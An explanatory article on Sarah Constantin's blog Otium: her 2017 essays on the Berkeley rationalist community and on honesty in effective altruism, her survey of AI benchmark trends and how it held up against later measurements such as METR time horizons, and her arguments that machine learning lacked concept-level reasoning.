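# Sarah Constantin's blog Otium and its essays on the rationalist community and AI progress

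## What is Otium, and what did it say about the rationalist community?

Otium is a blog by Sarah Constantin, a mathematician who has worked in machine learning. It publishes long essays on scientific questions, how to think well, artificial intelligence, and the rationalist community, a loose group of people who try to reason better and who often worry about AI. Two of its essays on that community and its neighbours, "EA Has a Lying Problem" (January 2017) and "The Craft is Not The Community" (August 2017), drew long replies that year.

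Constantin studied mathematics at Princeton and earned a doctorate from Yale in 2015. Her research was in applied harmonic analysis, which breaks complicated signals into simpler components. She then did data science at Palantir, a data-analysis company, and machine learning at Recursion Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, and Starsky Robotics, which was developing self-driving trucks. Later she founded a nonprofit to fund research on extending lifespan.

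Constantin has published on the WordPress blog Otium, on a GitHub site under her own name, and in *Rough Diamonds*, her Substack newsletter. The GitHub site holds copies of several of Otium's 2017 posts. In the newsletter, she lists the other two sites as her "old" blogs. Her writing on AI eventually moved to the newsletter, where she also covered many other subjects, including gene editing, fentanyl detectors and the firing of neurons in the spring and summer of 2024.

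The rationalist community grew up around the website LessWrong. Andy Matuschak's note *Rationalist* lists among its key people Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays (the "Sequences") were the site's founding texts, and Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. By 2017 much of the conversation had scattered to personal blogs, which Star's *List of Blogs* catalogued as a "diaspora". Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, shares many members with the rationalists. Some people in both groups fear the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human mental ability. Since about 2012, the dominant method in AI has been deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Constantin surveyed progress on AI benchmarks on Otium in 2017, and in her essays on the community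 she examined whether these people were any good at what they had set out to do.

### "The Craft is Not The Community"

*The Craft is Not The Community* (Constantin, 2017), the August essay, defines a company's culture as what the company rewards and punishes in practice, regardless of its stated values, and applies the same definition to communities. By that definition, Constantin concluded, the rationalists living in Berkeley, California, had one core value, "unconditional tolerance of weirdos." She meant this as praise. She lived among them and wanted to continue doing so. They had created several shared houses, a serious plan for a jointly built housing block, early plans for an unschooling centre, and the beginnings of mutual aid and dispute resolution. She thought that within ten years they might succeed at building an accepting community for their members.

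Constantin wrote that rationalists did badly at work aimed at the outside world. Her evidence for this is much thinner, since she names no failed project and doesn't say how many were attempted. She observes that some rationalists had founded successful startups and many more had good careers in technology, but that almost none of these ventures was a "rationalist" one, staffed from the community or serving it. Constantin herself worked in drug development at a company that hired biologists, engineers and data scientists regardless of their social ties.

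The essay's only appeal to measurement was partly wrong. Constantin doubted that a close-knit Berkeley community advanced the art of rationality because, she wrote, training in rationality did not improve people's scores on reasoning questions. She also recalled that community members did no better than other educated people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong. She then added a correction noting that LessWrong readers in a 2012 survey had scored significantly better on questions about cognitive bias than the participants in the original studies, and allowed that the community might be more rational than average after all. However, the survey does not show whether the community makes people better reasoners or attracts people who already reason well, and only the first would be a reason to put effort into the community for rationality's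 sake.

Constantin's main argument in the essay is that a group that tries to be both a home for its members and a workplace for an external goal will either reject people who need it or keep people who cannot do the job. Work with an external goal needs standards, so somebody has to be able to turn people away for incompetence and expect results from colleagues. A home exists for the good of the particular people in it, and "you can't fire the community and get another." She applied this to intellectual projects as much as to companies. She argued that AI research is a science that needs the strongest computer scientists available, and that recruiting mainly from one social circle does not help it. The research also does little for the circle, since it will not make anyone better at babysitting or at settling a quarrel between housemates. The study of good judgement needs psychologists and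 economists. Even philosophical conversation, if it is meant to improve discourse in general, should produce writing or teaching that strangers can use.

She offered a test for telling the two kinds of activity apart. A project belongs to community life if it changes only what is in its participants' heads and leaves no lasting product or document, even if it is registered as a nonprofit. She included stimulating talk among friends and charismatic movements, which she classed as entertainment. These could be good for the people involved, and she asked only that nobody call them progress for the world.

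She therefore proposed that members meet their needs for company, child-rearing and mutual aid together, but do their ambitious work in small, selective teams. These teams would follow the ordinary norms of industry and academia by judging people on their track records, measuring outcomes, and publishing or shipping their work. She expected friendships between the community and the teams to continue. She also thought the split would spare everyone constant arguments about who belonged in the community, since anyone frustrated that nobody nearby cared about their goal could look for collaborators elsewhere.

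Another rationalist, writing from New York, replied on LessWrong that Constantin had treated her most important observation as background. If Berkeley's culture really rewarded tolerance and comfortable living above all, the writer argued, then the community had lost its purpose and people should be alarmed. Gifted people were leaving other cities, and weakening the local groups there, to join what they thought was the centre of a serious undertaking. The writer accepted that much outward-facing work would always happen elsewhere. But the writer wanted the community to hold its members to rationalist standards, including some familiarity with the Sequences, so that the projects they started would inherit a culture able to resist outside pressure to be less truthful.

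Constantin and her critic agreed about the facts but disagreed about what a shared culture is for. Constantin thought a good team could get its standards from its own goal, while her critic thought standards were hard to keep up without a surrounding group that honoured them. Both relied on impressions, and the critic, writing from across the country, relied on Constantin's. One commenter on the essay suggested, as a middle position, that the rationalists were more like a club with shared ideas than a neighbourhood, and that they tolerated odd people because they took ideas seriously. Constantin replied that this might have been true around 2012 but no longer was.

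Her optimism about the home itself was also challenged. A participant quoted in a later LessWrong discussion, *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission*, had "mostly given up on the Berkeley rationality community as a possible village", believing that the people who had moved there were mostly selected for being bad at village life.

### The double crux with John Salvatier

Constantin soon tested the essay in a public "double crux" with John Salvatier at an alumni reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that teaches reasoning techniques. In this method, which CFAR invented, two people search together for a belief their disagreement depends on, one that would change both their minds if it proved false, instead of trying to win the argument.

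*Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"* reports Salvatier's objection to Constantin's division between mutual support and business, research or activism. He said it left out that a community can also be a place where people take an interest in one another's intellectual work. Constantin agreed that this mattered, but she doubted that the rationalists had an intellectual community worth preserving, because she saw little progress coming from it and thought it reasonable to start afresh.

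As an example, they discussed Salvatier's attempt to find the building blocks of creative thinking and ways to improve them. Constantin pointed out that he had held many conversations and run informal experiments but had no write-ups or papers and no psychologists as collaborators. She asked how an outsider could tell whether the work had any value. Salvatier replied that she overrated formality, and that the loose early stage, when a person plays with an idea or decides what to attempt, most influences everything that follows. He believed people could train themselves to do this better, and said that learning to do so had made him a more useful contributor to open-source software, for which he had built a statistics library. He added that the distant future will contain situations nobody has trained for, so general reflective ability will matter more than practised skills.

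She conceded much of this. Her own work in mathematics, code and prose came in bursts, and went far better when she had thought well beforehand. She agreed that philosophising well is rarer than executing well, and mentioned prominent computer scientists whose theories of general intelligence made no sense to her. She also dropped any demand for official science. Scott Alexander had described the bureaucratic ordeal of getting an ethics board to approve a psychiatric study that only involved giving patients a questionnaire. If formal research on people required that, she did not want to say that everyone who declined to do it was doing nothing.

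She still demanded results that another person could check. Her model was a programmer who times two programs and publishes the figures along with the code. She would believe such a report without peer review, because she could run the test herself if she doubted it. Salvatier's account of his own improvement falls short of that standard because it is one person's report, with no comparison and nothing to rerun. They ended by identifying their crux, which was whether the community's projects on better thinking were making progress. He thought they were, while she had yet to see convincing evidence. She granted that the community should support the projects if they were making progress.

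This is a limited retreat from August's position. In that essay, Constantin had asked members to evaluate work as people in industry and academia do; in the follow-up, she asks for a blog post with enough detail to repeat the work. She noticed that neither person had much interest in the community as a body with rules and members to govern. Both used it as a network through which they occasionally found interesting people, and both would judge a potential collaborator the same way whether or not that person was a member.

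### "EA Has a Lying Problem"

Seven months before the Berkeley essay, Constantin had raised a harsher version of the outsider's question about effective altruism. She asked whether a stranger could trust what the movement's organisations told the public. In "EA Has a Lying Problem", she quoted what leading figures had written on forums and Facebook, interpreted the attitude behind their words, and argued that the quotations pointed to a pervasive failure to value honesty.

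Two of her examples came from an argument about the Giving What We Can pledge, which asks people to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities for the rest of their lives or until they retire. Alyssa Vance, a rationalist blogger, had written about when taking the pledge might be unwise. In response, Ben Todd, the head of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggested that critics show their posts to the organisation concerned before publishing. He also said that answering such questions publicly took time and might bring little growth or fundraising. Constantin read this as a wish to avoid both answering criticism and hearing it in public. Robert Wiblin, also of 80,000 Hours, had said he would simply un-take the pledge if he no longer thought it was the best choice, which Constantin saw as a cavalier attitude to promises. He also speculated that people on the autism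 spectrum might read promises as more binding than others do, and she thought this treated a moral objection as a medical symptom.

Another example was Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which rates animal charities. Its page on leafleting described the evidence as "among the strongest bodies of evidence bearing on animal advocacy methods". Ben Hoffman explains in *Between honesty and perjury* that a reader could easily take this to mean the evidence was strong, even though no experiment supported leafleting, some evidence counted against it, and ACE admitted elsewhere that the evidence as a whole was very weak. Constantin also cited Intentional Insights, a group whose promotional methods the Centre for Effective Altruism had already repudiated, and asked whether it was a lone offender or the product of a climate that tolerated such methods.

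Five days after the essay, in *Response to Criticism*, Constantin (2017) took back a substantial part of it. She wrote that none of the people she quoted had lied, and that she should have used the word "dishonesty" instead. She also said she had attributed to Todd things he had not said. By her account, he published his organisation's mistakes, welcomed criticism in general, and wanted critics to check facts first because false but memorable accusations had destroyed organisations. She admitted that she had exaggerated for effect. She had claimed in the comments that this was deliberate, but now called that claim an untrue outburst.

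Constantin stood by her position on the pledge, arguing that a promise cannot be strong if the chance of changing one's mind later is no reason to hesitate before making it. She also defended choosing the worst quotations she could find. They could not show how common an attitude was, she argued, but they could justify suspicion, and several people had responded to her post by defending deception in a good cause. She also opposed clearing criticism in advance, arguing that a reporter who relied on the White House for stories about it would produce slanted work, and that a movement that heard only from its friends would have the same problem.

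Holly Elmore, an effective altruist, had raised the main objection to the moral argument. She asked how many lives the extra respect was worth if persuading "easy marks" to pledge saved more lives than persuading fewer people respectfully. Constantin conceded that she had left a premise unstated. She is a virtue ethicist who thinks honesty is part of living well and that giving to charity is optional, and many effective altruists believe neither. But she also argued in their terms that if everyone exaggerates the merits of whatever cause looks best, and encourages the public to exaggerate them further, errors compound as they do in a financial bubble, and a popular bad idea ends up with most of the money. Open criticism weakens support for bad ideas early. A calculation like Elmore's therefore has to include the damage to everyone's later judgement, which is hard to see in a single case,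 though the argument does not show that every deception does more harm than good.

Hoffman, who disclosed that he was a close friend of Constantin's, tried to restate the charge without calling anyone a liar. His reply distinguishes literal accuracy from an honest intent to inform. His example is a *New York Times* article reporting that only a third of a panel of economists thought school vouchers would help students. The figure was right (36 percent), but the article left out that just 19 percent disagreed. Hoffman argued that accuracy alone is enough in a courtroom, where the other side will supply whatever an advocate omits, but not where readers hear only one side. An organisation that asks for criticism to meet a higher standard than praise therefore gives up the safeguard an opponent provides, and owes its readers unusual candour in return. Hoffman argued that Todd had asked for this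 higher standard while also excusing organisations from answering critics when it did not help them grow. He blamed the movement's culture and said that Todd and Wiblin were sincere.

This version of Constantin's case is stronger because it still holds after her retractions. It also changes how to read the pledge example, where the problem was unclear wording more than bad faith. William MacAskill, then head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, compared the pledge to a wedding vow, a very significant reason to act but one that other reasons can override. He admitted that there was more confusion about it than he had realised. The person Wiblin was addressing when he made the autism remark is autistic and took no offence.

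Other readers thought the essay damaged what it was defending. Raemon (2017), in *Building Cooperative Epistemology*, agreed with most of Constantin's specific points but objected that a provocative title with a hazy use of "lying" fed the same appetite for outrage that degrades political debate. Raemon found Todd's comments entirely reasonable, since every organisation has limited time, and proposed that critics give their targets about a week to respond before publishing. One commenter on the post argued that every case Constantin cited had been challenged at the time, often by effective altruists themselves, and that the movement was more honest than almost any other group they could think of. Other commenters offered evidence for Constantin's view. One said he had several criticisms of the movement that he would probably never publish, because a frank version would do him too much social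 harm and a careful one would take too much time. Another pointed out that most of the movement's organisations measured success by people recruited and money moved, and that being honest doesn't increase either by much.

ACE's reply in that thread is the clearest sign that the essay had identified a real problem. The organisation rejected any suggestion that it had intentionally deceived people and said it had stated its uncertainty in many places on its site. But it had assumed that people would read the leafleting report from beginning to end. It put a longer disclaimer at the top of the page, took down a calculator that estimated how many animals a donation would spare, and added entries to its public list of mistakes. Critics had been objecting to the leafleting page since at least 2015.

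Readers still disagreed about the essay five years later. Nathan Young (2022) linked to it on the EA Forum in *EA has a lying problem*. He disliked the title but ranked the piece among the best three or so criticisms of the movement he had read, because it gave specific examples. One commenter wanted nobody else to spend time on it, citing Constantin's admitted exaggeration and the prizes that effective altruists by then offered for good critiques. Another partly agreed that it was dated, but added that "we shouldn't expect our critics to be saints".

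## What did "Performance Trends in AI" measure, and did its argument hold?

On 28 January 2017, Constantin published "Performance Trends in AI", a survey of how fast computers had improved at games, image and speech recognition, translation and language tasks. She took it for granted that deep learning had transformed the field, and wanted to know how much it had raised performance. It might have sped up progress beyond the existing trend, or it might mainly have let researchers turn more computing power and data into better scores. Computing power was growing exponentially anyway under Moore's law, which here means that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

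Constantin plotted the best scores in each field over time and looked for a discontinuity, a jump well above the earlier trend, when deep learning was introduced. She found one in image recognition and one in speech recognition, but none in chess, Go or language tasks. She could not tell for translation or arcade games.

### Games and the Elo scale

Chess programs have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings determines the ratio of their expected scores. In the formula Constantin used, a player rated E has strength Q = 10^(E/400), and players A and B should score in the ratio Q_A/Q_B, which equals 10^((E_A − E_B)/400). A lead of 400 Elo points gives an expected score ratio of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 gives 100 to 1. If an engine gains the same number of Elo points every year, the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's therefore grows exponentially.

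Constantin called this exponential growth in "absolute scores", which is too loose, because a player's share of the game points can't exceed 100 percent. The expected share is 91 percent with an Elo lead of 400, 99 percent with 800 and 99.9 percent with 1,200.

The Elo ratings of the best chess engines had risen in roughly a straight line, apart from a jump in 2008 that Constantin attributed to better hardware. The engine behind that jump, Rybka, searched through possible moves and used no deep learning. Giraffe, a deep learning engine that Matthew Lai of Imperial College London created in 2015, was rated only 2412, about the level of the best engines of the late 1990s. Constantin added that learning to recognise good moves from data was more impressive than brute-force search, and that engines like Giraffe might well improve with tuning.

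Constantin summarized her findings on games as "you get out what you put in." In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo was notably stronger than earlier programs, but it also used far more hardware and data. The AI researcher Miles Brundage had argued that these inputs made its strength unsurprising. In his graph of AlphaGo's results, each multiplication of the hardware added about the same number of Elo points, or fewer.

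The Atari results were harder to interpret. Researchers divided a program's margin over random play by a human tester's margin, so a score of 1 meant human level. Brundage's graph of these scores seemed to rise exponentially, and Constantin suggested that the same progress might be a straight line in Elo. That was only an analogy, because an Atari program has no opponent, and doubling its points doesn't double its odds of beating anyone. She left the verdict open because there were no results from before deep learning to compare with.

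### The error about image recognition

The main image test was ImageNet, a yearly contest in classifying photographs. Accuracy jumped in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's team won with the deep network now known as AlexNet, and then appeared to level off. Constantin first wrote that progress was slowing. But accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so gains must shrink as programs approach that limit, however quickly they eliminate the remaining errors. After someone pointed out this flaw, she put a correction at the top of the post and switched to the negative logarithm of the error rate.

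The invented figures below show the difference. The logarithm is in base 2, so each halving of the errors adds exactly 1.

| Year | Error | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy | Negative log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% | – | 2.64 |
| 2 | 8% | 92% | 8 points | 3.64 |
| 3 | 4% | 96% | 4 points | 4.64 |
| 4 | 2% | 98% | 2 points | 5.64 |

Someone looking at the accuracy column would think the research was running out of steam, although the program halves its errors every year.

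The real ImageNet results mostly support the correction. Eckersley and Nasser's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (2017) lists the winning error rates, which fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 in 2011, 16.4 in 2012, 11.7 in 2013, 7.4 in 2014 and 3.6 in 2015. The 2012 winner made 36 percent fewer errors than the previous year's winner, and the 2015 winner made 52 percent fewer. By this measure, 2012 looks more like the start of a faster trend than a single leap. Constantin was probably right about the jump, but the only earlier interval to compare it with is 2010 to 2011, when errors fell by 9 percent. Progress was also uneven, since the 2016 winner, at 3.0 percent, eliminated only 16 percent of the remaining errors.

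The correction also affected Constantin's conclusion that extra computing power brought diminishing returns in image recognition but steady returns in games, which she took to mean that far-superhuman ability was more likely in game-like fields. She had measured performance in games on a scale with no ceiling and in image recognition on a scale with one, so some of the contrast came from the choice of units.

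Progress on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, still showed a slowdown after the change of scale. The best error rate fell from 0.7–0.8 percent in 1998 to 0.4 percent within five years, and Constantin wrote that halving it again took 20 years. By Eckersley and Nasser's dates, it took about ten, from 2003 to 2013, still twice as long as the first halving.

Constantin found the other clear discontinuity in speech recognition. Progress on conversational speech had been levelling off until 2011, when researchers combined deep networks with the older statistical models and error rates dropped sharply. By 2016 Microsoft's system had a word error rate of 6.3 percent on Switchboard, a standard set of recorded phone conversations. Constantin judged that machines were still far from human accuracy and were improving linearly.

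### The follow-up on computing power

On 20 February 2017 Constantin published a follow-up with graphs of negative log error on six image benchmarks and a redrawn graph for ImageNet. All of them except possibly MNIST rose over time, and some were clearly straight lines. She concluded that returns to computing power had been roughly constant. If computing power grows exponentially while negative log error rises linearly, each doubling of computing power raises it by about the same amount, and each such gain takes twice as much computing power as the one before.

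She therefore expected researchers to get steady improvements in narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) by doing more of what they were already doing, "at least for a while." She did not expect progress to accelerate, because adding processors did not improve the algorithms' performance per processor.

The argument's weak point is that her graphs plot scores against dates and she only assumes that computing power kept pace with Moore's law. The winning ImageNet error rate fell from 16.4 percent in 2012 to 2.3 percent in 2017, halving about every 20 months. Under Moore's law, computing power per dollar doubles only about every 24 months. So bigger budgets, more data or better algorithms must have contributed to the improvement, unless each doubling of computing power more than halved the error rate.

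Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI later estimated the contribution of algorithms by measuring how much computation it took to reach a fixed level of performance. Seven years after AlexNet, researchers could train a network to the same accuracy with 44 times less computation, a halving every 16 months, whereas Moore's law would have cut the cost only 11-fold. This weakens the idea that deep learning improved scores only by making use of cheaper chips. It doesn't settle whether deep learning beat the older trend in 2012, since every network in the comparison used deep learning. Hernandez and Brown also warned that they had few data points, on only a few tasks.

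### Translation and language tasks

Constantin's evidence on translation was the weakest in the survey. Researchers usually score translation programs with BLEU, a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how many words and short phrases a program's output shares with a human translation. Google's new neural system of 2016 scored 0.404 from English to French and 0.263 from English to German. In a 2012 contest, the top scores were about 0.4 from Arabic to English, 0.32 from Chinese and 0.11 from Korean. She saw no improvement in these numbers.

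But a BLEU score depends on the language pair, the texts and the reference translations, and these figures differ in all three. The best Arabic-to-English score was 0.48 in 2008 and about 0.4 in 2012, though the field had probably not got worse at Arabic. People who compared Google's translations directly rated the neural ones 60 to 87 percent better. Constantin reported this and allowed that BLEU might be a poor guide to quality, so "unclear" was a fair verdict on translation, but the BLEU scores could not support the stronger claim that there had been no improvement. Eckersley and Nasser avoided this problem by plotting each language pair separately and labelling each score with the year of its test.

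For other language tasks, she used results from the Association for Computational Linguistics wiki. Programs had improved steadily at analogy questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, until they matched the average applicant, but none used deep learning. Neural networks first appeared in the results for a question-answering test in 2014, and they did not do much better than the best models of 2013. The top program for recognising paraphrases used matrix factorisation, an older technique.

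These results show that deep learning had not yet become the main approach to these tasks, but they show much less about what it could do on them. The analogy series doesn't test deep learning, and the question-answering series covers its first few years at most. The lack of a jump in such short series is much weaker evidence than the jump in image recognition.

### What she concluded about general AI

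Constantin wrote that there was "no empirical evidence from the world of deep learning" that "today's deep learning algorithms are headed for general AI in the near future." She thought the gains were real and likely to continue, and she did not claim that deep learning could never lead to general AI. She said that whether the algorithms could become general-purpose was perhaps a more theoretical question. Her data showed only that recent progress gave no reason to think they already were.

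Constantin agreed with Brundage that researchers had found general methods for building narrow systems, which did not amount to building general systems. She also looked for estimates of how well AI systems transferred what they learned from one field to another and found none, so her conclusion rested partly on a lack of measurements. Her more speculative suggestion, that deep learning suits sensory data better than concepts and symbols, went beyond what the graphs could show.

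### The EFF metrics project

The survey soon became a source for a larger one. Eckersley and Nasser worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and created their notebook to track progress across all of AI. EFF wrote in its announcement that there was no good single place to find the state of the art, and that it wanted to know which types of AI it should start engaging with on legal, political and technical safety questions. Eckersley and Nasser list Constantin's post among eight sources that inspired the project or supplied data, along with the Swedish chess ratings she had used and a collection of measurements by Brundage and Jack Clark.

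This shows that people doing similar work found her compilation useful, but not that they accepted her conclusions. The notebook also had an entry, under generalisation, for the ability she could not find measured. The test it proposed was whether a single system could solve every other solved problem there, and it listed this as unsolved. EFF has not updated the project since 2017.

### Chess and language after 2017

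Constantin's verdict on chess was out of date within a year. In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, had beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional engines. AlphaZero ran on specialised chips, so the match alone can't show how much of its lead came from the method. But OpenAI estimates that AlphaZero matched the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had built only a year earlier, with an eighth of the computation. Constantin had said that beating the hardware trend would take new algorithms, and they came quickly. Stockfish's developers added a neural network to their engine in 2020.

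The trend Constantin found in language did not predict later progress. In 2017 Google researchers introduced a network design called the Transformer. According to the same OpenAI analysis, it surpassed an influential neural translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less training computation. Developers then used Transformers to build language models, which learn to predict text and can be used for many different tasks. Language had looked like one of deep learning's weaker fields in 2017, but by 2026 debates about AI progress centred on language models that also wrote software and did mathematics. Constantin had fairly described the record up to January 2017, but that record contained almost nothing about the method that would soon matter most.

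### Measurements of 2025 and 2026

Researchers who ask Constantin's question today have better tools. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem she met with MNIST, that most tests become too easy before they can reveal a long trend. It links many benchmarks statistically to place models on one scale. The research group Epoch AI uses a similar technique for an index of mathematical ability, with a formula closely related to Elo. The chance that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, as if the question were a rated opponent. Another number for each question measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. These methods let researchers compare scores from different tests, which Constantin could not do with BLEU.

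Another measure uses human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed the 50 percent time horizon. This is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes successfully 50 percent of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers time human experts on each task, fit a curve relating a model's chance of success to the length of the task, and find where it crosses 50 percent. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and a model often finishes them several times faster than a person would.

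Constantin had looked for discontinuities by judging her graphs by eye. Epoch AI used both kinds of measure in a more formal search, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked which best predicted the later part. On three of four measures (its general capabilities index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and the mathematics index), progress had sped up since 2023. A pair of straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in text before answering and first appeared in 2024. The reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. The fourth measure, a set of machine learning tasks that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although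 it had only about a year of data from before the change.

Progress has therefore accelerated over time, which Constantin did not predict in her follow-up. However, her prediction was about returns per processor, while Epoch AI's graphs plot progress by release date. Over the same months, developers also began using more computation to produce each answer and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. The graphs do not show how much each of these causes contributed to the acceleration.

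The trend continued through 2026. METR's earlier plot showed the time horizon doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. But METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the plot in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), using tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. They found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

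The choice of scale still matters as much as it did for ImageNet. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure has units that always stand for the same amount of ability. If so, a straight or upward-bending line on a graph can't establish whether AI itself is accelerating. The time-horizon trend does hold under some changes of method. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.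 ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The newer evidence also bears on generality, which Constantin could not measure. The three series that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. METR's November update found models weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

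## Why did Otium hold that machine learning could not yet reason?

Constantin's benchmark survey left open whether deep learning could ever become general-purpose. She took up that question in *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* (21 February 2017), arguing that machine learning had no way to handle concepts and that larger networks of the same kind would not acquire one. She extended the argument in an October 2017 post on kinds of human thought and a February 2019 post on GPT-2, a program whose writing could pass for a person's if the reader wasn't paying close attention.

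### The missing theory of concepts

Constantin thought that if "strong AI" (her term for AGI) arrived within a century or so, it would come from a conceptual breakthrough. Her examples of major breakthroughs were neural networks, which she dated to 1957, and backpropagation, the usual method of training them. She counted new network designs, such as convolutional networks for images, as minor ones. She knew well-informed people who instead expected bigger versions of existing deep learning systems to reach human-level intelligence soon.

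Constantin, drawing on the writer David Chapman, held that researchers had no general way to assign probabilities to statements in predicate logic. Propositional logic joins whole sentences with "and", "or" and "not", so it can express "Socrates is mortal and Plato is mortal." Predicate logic adds "for all" and "there exists", so it can also express general statements such as "all men are mortal." Probability theory handles induction well, such as inferring from 999 mortal men that the next man is probably mortal too. But deducing that Socrates is mortal from a rule about all men takes predicate logic.

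Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a man. Suppose a program's data are images 64 pixels square. To give "all men are mortal" a probability, the program must sort the possible images into men and everything else. If the images are later 128 pixels square, the raw data change completely, and nothing guarantees that the new category of men will match the old one. Constantin used "percept" for a cluster of similar data points and "concept" for a category that stays the same when the data change in this way. People reason with concepts, and she didn't think anyone knew how to put them into a machine learning system.

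She supported this with a comparison to Bayesian models, which represent beliefs as probabilities and update them on evidence. A neural network is roughly a simplified Bayesian model. She argued that if researchers can't make the full model reason about "all men", they can't make the simplified one do it either. A commenter, Thomas Colthurst, pointed out that some calculations that aren't guaranteed to work in Bayesian networks generally do work in networks without loops. Constantin added his point to the post and said she would have to learn more. A larger gap is that her comparison covers only what researchers know how to design, while training can find solutions that nobody designed.

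She wrote that to disagree with her, a person would have to believe that deep networks would work out how to represent objects even if no human understood how. On that view, a robot learning to cross a room might form the concept of a chair, and even the rule that dropped objects fall. She was sceptical. She thought image networks worked because their designers already understood something about images, for instance that natural scenes are mostly smooth and break down efficiently into components at several scales. She also doubted that computing power alone would produce answers, because bigger screening programmes in biology had not reliably produced more successful drugs.

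In April 2017 a reader on LessWrong replied that neural networks were already doing something close to this. One network could add glasses to a picture of a face by arithmetic on its internal codes, and another had discovered rotation from flat pictures of faces. OpenAI had trained a network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single unit in it that tracked whether a review was favourable. Nobody had built these categories in, though none of the networks produced an explicit general rule, and another commenter thought that such concepts fitted one task and carried over to others mainly by luck. The reader also asked critics to name in advance the problems that would prove concept-level reasoning, so that they could not keep redefining "concept" as machines solved them. Constantin had given a condition in the essay under which its argument would be wrong, but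 had not named any such problems.

### Effortless and effortful thought

In *Distinctions in Types of Thought*, Constantin used human psychology to consider the gap between machine learning and reasoning. She labelled the post speculative and said she had not read much cognitive science. She mainly distinguished effortless from effortful mental activity. People see things without trying, but they look for something on purpose. A fluent speaker notices a grammatical mistake automatically, while a beginner has to hunt for it. Effort differs from focus, since a pianist can be absorbed in a familiar piece without straining. Constantin guessed that deep networks did the effortless kind of thinking, because they excelled at recognising patterns and learning movements, which practised people do without effort.

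She also distinguished explicit knowledge from implicit knowledge. The inverse square law of gravitation makes predictions from a few quantities that correspond to things in the world, such as masses and distances. A program that predicts the next word from word frequencies may also predict well, but it uses a vast number of variables that mean nothing to a person. Constantin thought that much of human thinking, including vision, probably resembled the word predictor. Deliberate reasoning took up little of an ordinary day, but she considered it the part of the mind that scientists understood least and that made human life distinctive.

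She then based her case against machine reasoning on awareness. She thought that in people, systematic reasoning usually requires effortful attention, which in turn requires awareness. She compared machine learning systems to people with blindsight, who can guess where an object is while sincerely reporting that they see nothing. Since the systems were not aware, she saw reason to doubt that they would be much good at reasoning. She admitted that she did not know whether these links held in principle or only in practice, and her inference depends on which is true.

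One commenter objected that if two systems respond identically to every input, differences in how they work inside don't matter. Another reader answered that the human method solves a very wide range of problems, so a program that works similarly is more likely to be general.

A more concrete dispute began when someone offered a research paper as an example of machine thinking. Its program answered questions about simple scenes, such as what shape the red object was, and Constantin was surprised at how well it did. Then she noticed that the researchers had trained it on the correct procedures for reaching the answers as well as on the answers. She replied that it had learned to recognise patterns in examples of reasoning, with direct access to the thinking process, which no human learner gets. One reader accused her of "weaseling out of the evidence." She said she did not hold her view very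 strongly and might have missed many advances.

Another commenter expected AI to look nothing like human thought for decades and then overtake people in "a brief blur." The commenter also thought engineers would build thinking machines before they understood thinking, as they had already done with perception. Constantin had found that implausible in February.

### GPT-2 and readers on autopilot

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on millions of web pages. It could continue any opening by adding one likely word after another, and OpenAI published some of its best samples. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Constantin reported that the samples looked entirely normal when she skimmed them but stopped making sense when she concentrated.

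One sample was a news report about the discovery of unicorns. A scientist names them "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn, though the name has nothing to do with a horn, and in the next sentence they have four horns. The report later suggests that unicorns arose when a human and a unicorn met, which presupposes that unicorns already existed. In an imitation of Tolkien, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Every phrase suits its genre and follows smoothly from the one before, so a reader notices the errors only by comparing two statements about the same thing.

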